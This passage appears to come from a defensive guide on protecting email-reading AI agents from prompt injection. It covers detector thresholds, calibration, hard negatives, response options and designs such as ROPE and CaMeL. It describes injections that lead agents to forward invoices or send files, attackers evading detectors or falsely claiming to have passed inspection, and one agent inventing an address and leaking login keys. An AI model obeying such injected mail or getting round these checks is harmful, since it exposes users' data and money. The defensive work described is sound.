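Suppose a wrongful hold costs £2, counting a minute or two of somebody's time and a late reply. A successful attack does £990 of damage, but the agent follows only one in five of the attacks that reach it, so a missed attack costs £198 on average. The scanner should hold a message when the probability of attack exceeds 2 / (2 + 198), or 1%. Many people would find this threshold surprisingly low, since about 99 of every 100 messages held just above it would be harmless.

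In the first row of the table, holding every flagged message costs about £2,000, slightly more than the damage it prevents (about £1,970). At a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, holding flagged messages costs about £200 and prevents the same damage.

The costs depend on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can send files to anyone without approval, a missed attack might cost £19,998 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.01%. An organisation with several agents may therefore want several thresholds for one scanner. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a builder doesn't need exact figures for either.

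The rule assumes that holding a message prevents the attack, which is untrue if a tired reviewer releases it. It also uses the same C_f for every wrongful hold, although delaying a newsletter does less harm than delaying a court notice. Where the difference is large, the builder can use a separate C_f for each kind of mail.

### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, but a raw score of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of attack. One reason is that attacks make up a far larger share of training data than of real mail. For example, 47% of the samples were malicious across the 18 datasets that *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used to train and test detectors. Calibration adjusts the scores so that about 1% of the messages given a 1% probability are attacks.

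A simple method is to divide the scores into bands and count how many test attacks and how many harmless messages fall into each. The two groups can come from separate collections, which helps because an organisation may have very few real attacks of its own. For each band,

odds of attack = (attacks per harmless message in real mail) × (share of attacks in the band) / (share of harmless messages in the band)

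The next table uses invented shares and one attack in 10,000 messages, as in the earlier illustration.

| Score | Share of attacks | Share of harmless messages | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 80% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 15% | 1.8% | 0.08% |
| Below 0.5 | 5% | 98% | 0.0005% |

The scanner should hold only the top band of messages if the cost threshold is 1%. If the threshold is 0.01%, it should also hold the middle band, even though fewer than one in a thousand messages in that band is an attack.

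Since the true rate of attacks is unknown, a builder should repeat the calculation with several rates. At one attack in 1,000 messages, the probabilities in the top two bands rise to 29% and 0.8%, and a 1% threshold still leads to the same decision. At one in 100,000, the top band's probability falls to 0.4%, and the calculation alone wouldn't justify holding any messages. If the decision is this sensitive to the rate, a builder may prefer to lower C_f by choosing a less disruptive response than holding the message.

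Detectors can also be overconfident. Shire and Kim corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the sum z inside the logistic formula by a constant before converting it to a score. Their best constant for DeBERTa was about 2, which would lower a score of 0.98 to 0.88. Scaling roughly halved the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, from 1.1 to 0.5 percentage points. But the classifier still flagged 38.3% of a set of harmless, attack-like prompts, the same as before. Scaling moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it, and keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't separate messages that the detector confuses.

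A calibrated score can also be badly wrong for one kind of message. In one of Shire and Kim's training runs, 32% of the harmless, attack-like prompts scored 0.9 or more. A company that receives many security newsletters may need to calibrate their scores separately. Otherwise, it will hold newsletters based on a probability that is correct only for its mail as a whole.

### Harmless messages that resemble attacks

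The best-known set of hard negatives is NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced to measure over-defence, the tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Li and Liu compared how often words appear in attacks and in harmless text, then had a language model and three human evaluators discard unsuitable candidates, leaving 113 trigger words such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. Four open detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences.

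Hashmi and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of NotInject. When they added NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged only 0.6% of the held-out examples, while F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. They also tried raising the threshold without retraining, until a detector flagged about 5% of NotInject. At that setting, a detector trained on LLMail-Inject caught only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks, because the scores of attacks and NotInject's hard negatives overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

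The 0.6% from training on hard negatives may not apply to other harmless mail. One language model wrote all of NotInject from one list of words, so the training and test sentences have a lot in common. In a more demanding test, Shire and Kim added 419 hard negatives to DeBERTa's training data and measured false positives on two kinds of harmless prompt. They had written the first kind themselves, in a style close to the new training examples. They selected the second from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing prompts on topics such as security and system prompts.

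| Harmless prompts | Flagged before the extra training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Taken from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that resembled the new examples but barely reduced them on other prompts. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Because the test prompts were chosen to be difficult and weren't email, these percentages don't predict how many messages a scanner would flag in an office, but they show that a low false-alarm rate on one set of hard negatives is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training on examples from the same public collections would have closed the gap. For an email scanner, the equivalent test would be to train on some hard negatives from the organisation's own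 mail and test on others.

The remaining false alarms can suggest what to collect. When Hashmi and colleagues examined a sample of their detector's errors on NotInject, 30% were harmless technical instructions and 26% were discussions of security or software platforms. An office would receive plenty of both. Another 20% used a trigger word in a different sense, and 16% were creative writing or role-play.

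### A staged detector and later attacks

Hashmi and colleagues treat an attack on an email agent as a chain of stages, from retrieval of the message to a tool call with the attacker's recipient and text. The contest's data records how far each submission got. Hashmi and colleagues used these records to build a detector with six components:

1. A word- and character-counting classifier gives a general score for attack-like text.
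2. Separate classifiers estimate whether the message will get past the defences, trigger the tool, and produce the right recipient and content.
3. A selection step reduces or removes the influence of a classifier for complete success, which had few examples to learn from.
4. Consistency checks compare the message with the user's request, as described earlier.
5. Written rules look for attempts to override instructions, commands to use tools, and disguised text.
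6. A logistic formula combines all of these into one risk score.

The detector has two thresholds. The review threshold maximises F1 and suits systems where a person checks flagged messages. The strict threshold keeps false positives on NotInject low and is meant for blocking a message or asking for confirmation.

Hashmi and colleagues tested how well such classifiers predict future attacks. When they divided the contest's submissions at random into training and test data, a classifier that predicted whether a submission would trigger the tool had an F1 of 0.527. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, its F1 fell to 0.077. Even choosing the threshold using the second phase's outcomes raised it only to 0.137. The F1 for predicting complete success fell from 0.167 with the random split to zero with the split by phase.

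The random split gave too favourable a result because contestants submitted many variants of the same email, and some ended up in both the training and test sets. F1 also fell because tool calls dropped from 11.1% of submissions to 6.3% in the second phase, which lowers F1 by itself. The organisers had also strengthened the assistant and its defences, so an email that would have triggered the tool in February might not have done so in March. The classifier was predicting which attacks would work, not separating attacks from harmless mail, so an F1 of 0.077 doesn't mean that a scanner would miss 92% of later attacks.

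Fomin tested more directly how well a probe separates malicious from harmless text. With randomly divided data, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then repeatedly trained it on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. Another classifier used the same model's activations to identify which dataset a sample came from, with up to 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could score well by recognising the source.

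Hashmi and colleagues also conclude that the later stages of an attack are easier to predict. Once the agent had called the tool, their classifier predicted whether the recipient was the attacker's with an F1 of 0.969 on the random split and 0.939 on the second phase. But by the contest's counts, about 84% of first-phase tool calls had that recipient, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 0.91. The AUROC in the second phase was 0.625, only moderately better than chance. The case for checking a tool call's recipient with ordinary code doesn't depend on this result.

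The next table compares the staged detector with an LLM judge that runs on GPT-4.1-mini without special training. The strict version includes the consistency checks, which the review version leaves out.

| Detector | False positive rate on NotInject | Recall on NVIDIA's attacks | F1 on BIPIA | F1 on LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, review threshold | 27.7% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| Staged, strict threshold | 2.1% | 2.33% | 0.732 | 0.665 |
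| LLM judge, default threshold | 1.5% | 75.2% | 0.630 | 0.919 |
| LLM judge, strict threshold | 1.8% | 75.2% | 0.625 | 0.891 |

NVIDIA's set contains only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would also have a recall of 100%. The strict threshold eliminated nearly all of that recall. The consistency checks caused some of the loss, but in a version without them, changing the threshold still cut recall from 100% to 12.4%. The judge did better on everything except BIPIA and had the higher average F1. The staged detector's advantage is that it can run on local hardware without calling a language model for every message.

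Across five benchmarks, the staged detector's F1 at the strict threshold averaged 0.406. The best of five published text classifiers averaged 0.216, and none of those classifiers caught any of NVIDIA's attacks. The comparison favours the staged detector because Hashmi and colleagues had trained it on parts of LLMail-Inject, BIPIA and NotInject but used the classifiers as published. The classifiers are also fairly old and don't include the detectors that did best in Liu's study.

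The last test added harmless text to the attacks. Adding random harmless emails didn't reduce recall, and adding the emails that the detector scored as safest reduced it only slightly. An attacker who knew the detector's weights could do better by choosing words that strongly lower the score, because enough negative terms in the logistic formula's sum can cancel the positive ones. Keeping the weights secret helps, though an attacker who can test many messages may still learn some of the weights.

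### A test procedure

The results above suggest four sets of test messages, each with its own measure.

| Test set | Contents | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | Several recent months of the organisation's own messages | False positive rate, and the share of the agent's tasks that a false alarm interrupts |
| Hard negatives | Security newsletters, automatic notices, technical instructions, colleagues' requests | False positive rate, reported separately |
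| Later attacks | Attacks that appeared after the detector's training data ends | Recall, overall and for attacks that work on the organisation's agent |
| Adaptive attacks | Messages that testers revise after each failure | Number of attempts before one succeeds |

Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary mail requires reading only the flagged messages, because attacks are so rare that counting every unflagged message as harmless barely changes the rate. With 30,000 messages and a rate of 1%, that means reading about 300. The builder should set the threshold using the older messages, then measure the rate on the newer ones without changing the threshold. Using the same messages for both makes the detector look better than it is.

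The detector must receive each message in the form the agent's framework will pass on, because formatting alone can cause false alarms. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, a widely available text classifier, flagged 1.2% of plain-text business emails, but 30.1% of structured tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, labeled a routine password-change confirmation an attack, with complete confidence. Removing the field names from the AgentDojo output cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its recall at the default threshold.

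Liu also counted interrupted tasks, which measure the disruption to users better than the percentage of messages wrongly flagged. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, because a single false alarm can stop a task that uses several tool outputs. If an agent reads 20 emails to write a summary and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 18% of summaries will be missing at least one harmless email.

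To create attacks, the builder should insert text from a published collection into copies of the organisation's own messages, in an isolated test mailbox. The attacks then have the same signatures, layouts and subjects as the harmless mail, so the detector can't succeed by recognising where a message came from, as Fomin's detector could. Splitting the attacks by date keeps later techniques out of the training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend splitting their data by team, since one team's submissions tend to resemble each other. The test also needs enough attacks to measure recall precisely. If a scanner catches 99 out of 100, its true recall could be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%.

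Testing with a fixed set of attacks makes a scanner look better than it is, because real attackers can change a message that fails. According to Fomin, Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences in 2025 by adapting their attacks to each. Testers should therefore be able to adapt their attacks too, within a set number of attempts. In the first round, they should know only what an outside sender could observe. In the second, they should also have the scanner's verdicts and a description of how it works. The first round is closer to an ordinary attack, while the second shows what would happen if the design became known. The number of attempts matters because an attacker's chance of success grows with each one.

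A scanner's average error rate over all mail can hide a group of people for whom it barely works. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT classifier flagged 0.2% of harmless medical text and about 25% of harmless legal text, although the legal figure varied widely between training runs. It also missed more than half the attacks in computer code. Length can also matter. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false positive rates for several other detectors on long harmless documents.

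The builder should report results separately by language, message length and type of sender, such as colleagues, known suppliers, automatic systems and strangers. Shire and Kim tested only English, so their results don't show how a scanner would treat Polish or Arabic mail. Small groups need extra messages, because if the ordinary mail includes only 150 Polish messages and the scanner flags none, the true false-alarm rate for Polish could still be about 2%.

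The builder should repeat the tests on a regular schedule and after any change to the detector, the agent's model or how the software prepares messages. Retraining requires a new threshold even if the training data stays the same. When Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times with different random starting points, the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 hardly changed. A team that kept its old threshold after retraining could flag far more or far less mail than it intended. Each round of testing also needs some new messages, because results on messages already used to adjust the scanner no longer show how it will treat new mail.

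## Acting on the verdict

The cost rule compares holding a message with letting it through, but a builder has other options. The builder can deliver the message to the user without showing it to the agent, or let the agent read it after removing the tools an attacker would need. Because these responses are less disruptive than holding mail, a builder can use them on messages with lower scores.

### The range of responses

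The table runs from the most severe response to the least.

| Response | Cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the message at delivery | Nobody in the organisation can recover a genuine message | Known malware, or a faulty format with no single safe interpretation |
| Quarantine it | Delay, and a reviewer's time | A probable attack that could also harm a person |
| Deliver it to the user but not the agent | The user has to handle it without help | Text aimed at the agent, in mail that is safe for a person to read |
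| Remove the suspect part | Possible loss of meaning | Hidden text, or an attachment that the rest of the message doesn't depend on |
| Let the agent read it with fewer tools | The agent can't finish tasks that need the missing tools | Doubtful mail in a summary or a search |
| Require approval for later actions | Interruptions, and approvals out of habit | Doubtful mail that may call for a payment, a reply or a deletion |
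| Deliver it and log the verdict | No protection at the time | Low scores, and the trial period of a new scanner |

Services that reject mail differ in whom they notify. AgentMail, an email service built for agents, accepts an infected message and then discards it without notifying the sender or the application, according to its *Spam & Virus Detection* documentation. Nylas' *message.rejected* describes a notice that gives the application the sender, recipients and subject of any message rejected for a virus, so somebody can ask a real customer to send the file again. Silently discarding suspected injections would be a bad policy, because in the invented example of a day with 10,000 messages, it would have destroyed 199 harmless ones without anyone knowing.

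Quarantine keeps those messages recoverable, but someone has to review them. The scanner flagged 244 messages that day, and spending two minutes on each would take about eight hours.

A system can deliver mail to the user but withhold it from the agent. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a policy that lets administrators stop Copilot from summarising or drawing on email from external senders. The policy doesn't depend on a score, so it excludes harmless external mail too. That may suit an office whose staff use Copilot mainly for internal work, but it would leave a customer-service agent with almost nothing to read. A framework could instead withhold only flagged messages, but it would have to block every route to their text, including search results, attachments and quotations in colleagues' replies.

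Removing part of a message works best when the part was hidden, because the user wouldn't notice its absence. Removing a visible sentence is riskier, because the sentence may have been legitimate and its removal can change the message's meaning, as when a contract loses one of its conditions. The software should scan what remains and tell the user that it removed something.

The framework can withdraw the tools for sending and deleting mail before the agent reads a doubtful message, and a user who wants only a summary loses nothing. The tools should stay unavailable while the message's text remains in the agent's context, even if the user moves on to another request. The framework should also withdraw any tool that opens web addresses, since an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Withdrawing tools does not prevent an injection from distorting the summary.

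If the agent needs its tools, the framework can ask the user to approve each risky call. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments from the call rather than the agent's description of it, which an injection may have influenced. People who approve dozens of calls a day will probably stop reading them, so approval is best kept for actions that are hard to reverse or that the user didn't specify.

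Logging is a sensible way to introduce a new scanner. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode for its runtime protection, which checks AI agents on a user's computer. This mode records detections but lets the agent continue, so administrators can check the scanner's accuracy before it blocks anything.

### Enforcing the verdict outside the model

The easiest way to use a verdict is to put a warning in the agent's context, such as a note that the next email scored 0.8 for injection. The warning may help, but the rest of the context, including the attacker's text, also affects what the model does. An attacker who expects such warnings can falsely state in the email that it has already passed inspection.

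Code outside the model can enforce the verdict, because the framework fetches every message and runs every tool call. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, classes hardened system prompts and spotlighting as prevention, and user consent and deterministic blocking as ways to limit the damage.

Microsoft's runtime protection uses hooks, which are points where an agent's software lets another program inspect what it is doing. It checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result afterwards. In block mode it stops the action, notifies the user and alerts the security team. It is now generally available on Windows for agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. These agents run on the user's computer, so the product won't automatically protect an email agent on a remote server, but that agent's builder can add checks at the same points. A check after the agent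 retrieves a message would withhold or edit it, and a check before each tool call would block any tools the agent is no longer allowed to use.

The agent shouldn't be able to reverse a verdict. If it has a tool for releasing quarantined mail or editing the list of trusted senders, an attacker can send another message with an injection that tells it to use that tool. Letting the agent read the spam folder is also risky, because the messages there may contain injections. AgentMail requires separate permissions to receive events about spam, blocked mail and unauthenticated mail, so a developer can leave those permissions out of the agent's credentials.

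### Timing and scanner failures

A verdict has to arrive before the step it is meant to stop. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus, an agent connected to Gmail, warned its owner about a malicious email only after acting on its content, a flaw the company has since fixed.

The same problem can arise in ordinary software if the message and its verdict travel separately. In AgentMail's monitor mode, the application gets the verdict as a separate event, which identifies the message but doesn't contain it. An application that starts the agent as soon as the message arrives could act before it has the verdict. AgentMail also warns that notice of a manual release may arrive before the message. The application should mark each new message as pending and let the agent read it only after recording a verdict.

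Sometimes the scanner crashes or runs out of time and returns no verdict. A system fails open if it then lets the message through, and fails closed if it holds the message. If the scanner went down for 20 minutes on the invented day, about 140 messages would arrive unscanned, with fewer than one attack among them on average. The risk of failing open looks small if outages are unrelated to attacks, but an attacker may be able to cause an outage with a message that takes too long to scan. Unscanned mail could then contain far more attacks than usual.

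The system can deliver an unscanned message to the user but withhold it from the agent until a retry of the scan succeeds. The user then gets urgent mail on time. Some of it may be ordinary phishing, though a separate filter may still catch that. The check before a tool call should usually fail closed, because sending a payment an hour late does less harm than sending it to a thief.

mails.ai still delivers messages it can't scan, giving them a score of 0.5 and the label "scan_unavailable". Its recommended code holds any message that scores 0.5 or more or has no score. A developer who held only messages scoring above 0.5, or treated a missing score as zero, would pass unscanned mail to the agent. Anyone calibrating the scores should exclude unscanned messages.

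### Keeping the verdict with the text

An agent can copy an attacker's text into its own output without the verdict attached. If it summarises a doubtful email and saves the summary in its memory, the summary has no score, and the next day the agent may treat it as its own knowledge. Drafts, calendar entries and quoted replies can carry the text in the same way.

To prevent this, the framework can record which messages were in the context when the agent produced each item, and apply the strictest restriction on any of those messages to the item. However, restrictions then spread. One doubtful email in a summary of twenty emails restricts the whole summary, then everything that draws on it, and after a few weeks perhaps most of the agent's memory. Processing doubtful messages in a separate context slows the spread, and a person can lift a restriction after checking the item.

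Some saved items need more than a label, because the agent later relies on them as fact. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for records an agent can both write and trust, the check on writing a value be at least as strict as the check on any action that later uses it. For example, if an agent may pay any account in the supplier list, it mustn't be able to copy an account number from an ordinary email into that list. Otherwise an attacker only has to get the number into the list before asking for the payment.

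Verdicts also go out of date, because detectors improve and the page behind a link can change after delivery. Microsoft checks links again when a user clicks them, and its last stage of protection acts on mail already in mailboxes. If a new scan finds an attack in a message the agent has already read, the message has to be removed and the framework has to stop any pending actions, though it can't recall mail that has already been sent. The framework also has to find the notes and drafts that drew on the message and list the tool calls that followed it.

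Agents also need protection from mail that arrived before the scanner was in place. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Microsoft's new injection check runs before delivery, while its rule against using external email also covers messages already in the mailbox. Copilot can also read shared mailboxes the user can access, so scanning only personal mailboxes leaves some of the mail it can read unscanned.

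### Microsoft Defender and mails.ai

Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) is a notice to administrators about injection scanning in Microsoft Defender for Office 365. Microsoft published it on 9 July, as the feature entered public preview. An update on 2 September delayed general availability from early September to early October.

| | Microsoft Defender for Office 365 | mails.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | High-confidence phishing, with a tag that names prompt injection protection | A score from 0 to 1, with the categories that matched |
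| Default response | Quarantine before delivery | Delivery to the developer's code |
| Who decides what to hold | Microsoft, with exceptions that administrators can add | The developer |
| Correcting a false alarm | An administrator releases the message and can report the error to Microsoft | Whatever process the developer builds |
| Who gets it | Customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, on by default | All customers, at the base price |

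Microsoft and mails.ai use "quarantine" differently. Microsoft holds the message where neither the user nor the agent can reach it. At a score of 0.95 or more, mails.ai marks the message as quarantined but still delivers it to the developer's code. If that code ignores the mark, the agent gets the email. *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound* defends delivering the message by arguing that a security product shouldn't quietly make messages disappear.

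Microsoft's design suits an organisation with nobody to write its own handling code. It uses administrators' existing phishing quarantine and reports, and it protects every agent that reads the mailbox. But it responds the same way whether a message would deceive a person or only an AI assistant, so a user may lose access to a message they could have read safely. Microsoft's notice also doesn't mention a milder response for less certain cases. A message that narrowly escapes detection presumably reaches the agent like any other mail, and the organisation needs a check in the agent's framework to restrict it.

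With mails.ai, a developer can use the whole range of responses. An agent that only sorts mail might read a message that scores 0.6, while an agent that issues refunds holds it for a person to review. The developer also has to build the review queue, decide who may release messages and keep the records. A small team may write the one line of code that checks the score and never build the rest. Neither company's description gives a recall or a false positive rate, so a buyer has to test both scanners on its own mail.

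### Restrictions that apply whatever the score

Every response described so far depends on the scanner detecting something. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injections will happen and to design systems that contain the damage. This requires some limits on every message, including those that score zero.

One method divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and has tools, but never reads the mail. The reading model reads the mail and has no tools, so an injection can make it return a false date but can't make it send anything. Code passes the extracted values between them.

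CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, combines this separation with permissions that depend on where each value came from. It turns the user's request into a program, so text in an email can't add a step. As the program runs, CaMeL records the source of every value. A policy can then block sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email, even if the task involves sending a file.

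The separation fails when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. Ma and colleagues tested PFI, a related design that replaces untrusted text with placeholders before the planning model sees it. When a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in John's latest email, the agent reported that it couldn't find any recent email from John. In another task, the user asked it to send login keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. Because PFI had hidden the address, the agent made one up and sent the keys there, leaking them without any attacker involved.

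ROPE, which Ma and colleagues proposed in August 2026, lets the agent read everything and instead restricts the values in its tool calls.

1. Before deployment, the builder lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, and marks the sensitive parameters, such as the recipient of a payment. Each parameter gets a default rule.
2. For each task, a language model called the router reads the user's request, but none of the retrieved mail, and adjusts the rules. A value may have to appear in the request, or it may also come from a sender the user named or from the user's own records. Some actions, such as deleting a repository, need a target named in the request. The wording of an email is usually unrestricted.
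3. As the agent works, ordinary code labels each piece of text by its verified origin. It ignores what the text claims about itself.
4. Before a call runs, the code checks its sensitive values against the rules.

In symbols, the code allows a call to tool f with arguments x only if

xₚ ∈ Aₜ(π(f, p)) for every sensitive parameter p

where π(f, p) is the rule for that parameter and Aₜ is the set of values that the rule accepts at step t. The rules stay fixed during a task, but the set can grow as the agent reads more text from accepted sources. A value must match as a whole, so a trusted email that mentions notexample.com doesn't authorise example.com. The check never reads untrusted text, so an attacker can't change its decision about a given value by rewording the injection.

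Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with other defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require the agent to change its plan. The figures are for an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | No restriction | 46.7% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the request, with limited updates | 18.3% |
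| PFI | Hides untrusted text from the planning model | 15.0% |
| Progent | Sets permissions for tool calls based on the request | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program based on the request | 0% |

ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the agent completed 22 tasks instead of 28. With DRIFT, 3.2% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers used software that rewrote each attack to beat the defence, that rate rose to 7.4% with DRIFT and barely changed with ROPE.

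The comparison probably favours ROPE. Three of its five authors also helped create AgentDyn, whose changing tasks are especially hard for a design with a fixed program. CaMeL's score of zero therefore doesn't show that it would fail at simple work, such as finding an invoice and forwarding it to an address in the request. ROPE's result also depends on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. With three cheaper routers, the agent completed 20.0% to 23.3% of its tasks, and 1.6% to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Preventing those routers from loosening any default rule stopped every attack but reduced task completion to 15.0% to 18.3%.

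Across two benchmarks and four agent models, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to its user. ROPE doesn't check those answers, so it wouldn't prevent a distorted summary. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen, and only a check on the outgoing message could have caught that. In the remaining seven, the user had let untrusted text supply the sensitive value.

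ROPE also blocks legitimate tasks of that last type. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Anyone could have written that number, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 attack-free runs that failed after ROPE refused an action, 83 failed because the correct value came only from an untrusted source.

### A supplier's new bank details

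Suppose a company's agent has to pay the week's invoices. A longtime supplier emails that it has changed banks and asks for its next payment of £1,840 to go to a new account. The email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the scanner scores it 0.55.

The score is weak evidence, because a short, direct request can get a similar one, and the calibrated probability of attack may be well under 1%. The authentication results would be the same if a thief were using the supplier's account. Quarantine would delay a notice that is probably genuine, and the reviewer would have no better evidence than the scanner. Removing the bank details would remove the information the message was sent to deliver.

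The builder can instead let the agent read the email and control the payment.

1. The framework delivers the email to the user and the agent. While its text is in the agent's context, the agent can't edit supplier records, and it can pay only accounts already on file.
2. The agent reports that the supplier says it has a new account and that the payment is waiting.
3. The framework shows someone in the finance department the old account, the new account, the amount and the original email. It takes these from the company's records and the message, not from the agent's summary.
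4. That person phones the supplier on the number already on file. A number in the email could belong to the thief.
5. If the supplier confirms the change, the person updates the record and the agent can pay. If not, the security team quarantines the email, looks for others from the same account and checks what the agent did after reading it.

The procedure requires a phone call and may cause a day's delay. It should be the same for a score of 0.05, because payment fraud needn't contain anything an injection scanner would recognise.

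ROPE wouldn't necessarily stop this fraud. If the user had told the agent to follow the supplier's payment instructions, the router could accept the new account number from the supplier's authenticated email. ROPE assumes that the verified sender wrote the message, which may not be true if the account has been stolen. A rule that accepts payment details only from the company's own records would block the payment. The company can make that rule a default that no request may loosen.

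### Release, appeal and records

Even a precise rule can flag harmless mail for unexpected reasons. Microsoft searched for hidden text by looking for a range of invisible characters, and the first version of the search caught legitimate messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. A recipient would have seen at once that the messages were harmless, so a quarantine needs a way for recipients to object.

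In Defender, reviewing high-confidence phishing requires at least the Security Administrator or Compliance Administrator role, according to O365Reports. This keeps users from releasing an attack that has fooled them, but the user often knows best whether a message was expected. Users could see a list of held messages, with each sender and subject in plain text without links, and ask a trained reviewer to release one. The agent shouldn't read that list, because an attacker can put an injection in a subject line. Users also need enough time to ask, since Defender deletes quarantined messages after 15 days by default.

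Releasing a message to the user and releasing it to the agent should be separate decisions. A security newsletter that quotes an attack, for example, may be safe for the user to read but not for the agent. Exceptions should be narrow. Microsoft's customers can use an allow list for mail that the scanner wrongly blocks, but allowing a supplier's whole domain would also admit mail from a hijacked account there. Releasing only the blocked message is safer, as is limiting the exception to one kind of message and giving it an expiry date.

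For each verdict, the record should identify the message, the exact text the scanner received and the detector version. It should also include the score, categories, threshold and response and, if someone released the message, who did so and why. Investigators can trace the damage from a wrong verdict more easily if the record also lists the tool calls the agent made with the text in its context. Some products already record part of this. Microsoft marks Copilot interactions in which it detected an injection from a SharePoint file, and identifies the file. AgentMail sends one event when it holds a message and another when someone releases it.

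AgentMail's events contain message identifiers but no content, which is a good model for the main log. Copying suspicious emails into the log could spread private data and prompt injections, because many people may have access to it and a company may use another AI agent to analyse it. The original text can stay in a restricted store.

Reviewers' decisions also give an estimate of the scanner's precision on real mail. Messages they release can serve as hard negatives in later training and tests, but a second person should check a sample first. Otherwise, an attack released by mistake will train the next version of the detector to let similar attacks through.

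## Checking mail before the agent sends it

A scanner for incoming mail has to predict what a message might make the agent do. Once the agent proposes to send something, the tool call contains the actual recipients, text and operation to run. Software can check these even if every earlier check missed an injection, or if the agent included the wrong thing without being attacked. Hashmi and colleagues' finding that later stages of an attack are easier to predict also favours checking at this point, though their evidence for it was weak.

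The agent must not be able to bypass the check. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) puts a wrapper around the tool that sends email. The wrapper captures the recipients, subject and body of each proposed message and releases only the exact draft that passed the check. If the agent then tries to send a different body, the wrapper inspects that too. To judge a message's purpose, the wrapper also needs the user's request and a record of what the agent read.

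### Who will receive the message

The simplest check is still a list of approved addresses. Nylas estimates that most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses, but gives no source. Its guide tells developers to check the To, Cc and Bcc fields, but its sample code checks only To. An injection could get past that code by adding a blind copy, which the other recipients wouldn't see.

A list can also permit more than its author intended. Approving gmail.com lets the agent write to anyone with an address there, and an approved address may belong to a mailing list. Geene's *Email Prompt Injection Defense*, another guide from Nylas, acknowledges that data can leak through an approved internal address that automatically forwards its mail.

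A fixed list of allowed recipients doesn't suit an agent that answers customers, because new people write to it every day. The software can instead check whether the user has written to an address before. In a job like sales, most first-time recipients are genuine, so it's better to check a message to a new address further than to block it. The agent might send a new customer an ordinary reply automatically but need approval to attach a file. An address that differs by one character from a regular correspondent's is more suspicious than an unfamiliar one. To avoid sending a message to the wrong person with the same name, the software can check whether the chosen address appears in the thread that the agent is answering.

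The software can also record where the agent found an address. Proton Bridge MCP, a program that connects AI assistants to Proton Mail accounts, does this, as its developer explains in Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026). The assistant can write to an address that has appeared in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To header, but not to one that has appeared only in a message's body or attachments. If an email tells the assistant to forward all invoices to an address that appears only in the email's text, the program refuses to send them. To allow such an address, the user has to add it to a configuration file that the assistant can't edit.

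However, the sender of an email controls its headers. A stranger who asks for invoices to be sent to the address they are writing from would count as a correspondent, and so would anyone they copied in. The rule also refuses a colleague's genuine request to send a report to somebody whose address appears only in the body of the email. ROPE handles the stranger better, because it accepts an address only from sources that the user's request allows. The developer's account is useful as a design, but it doesn't show how many attacks the rule stops.

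### Finding sensitive content

Data loss prevention traditionally starts with patterns. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit that the Luhn checksum can test:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled or not.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10.

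In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number is valid.

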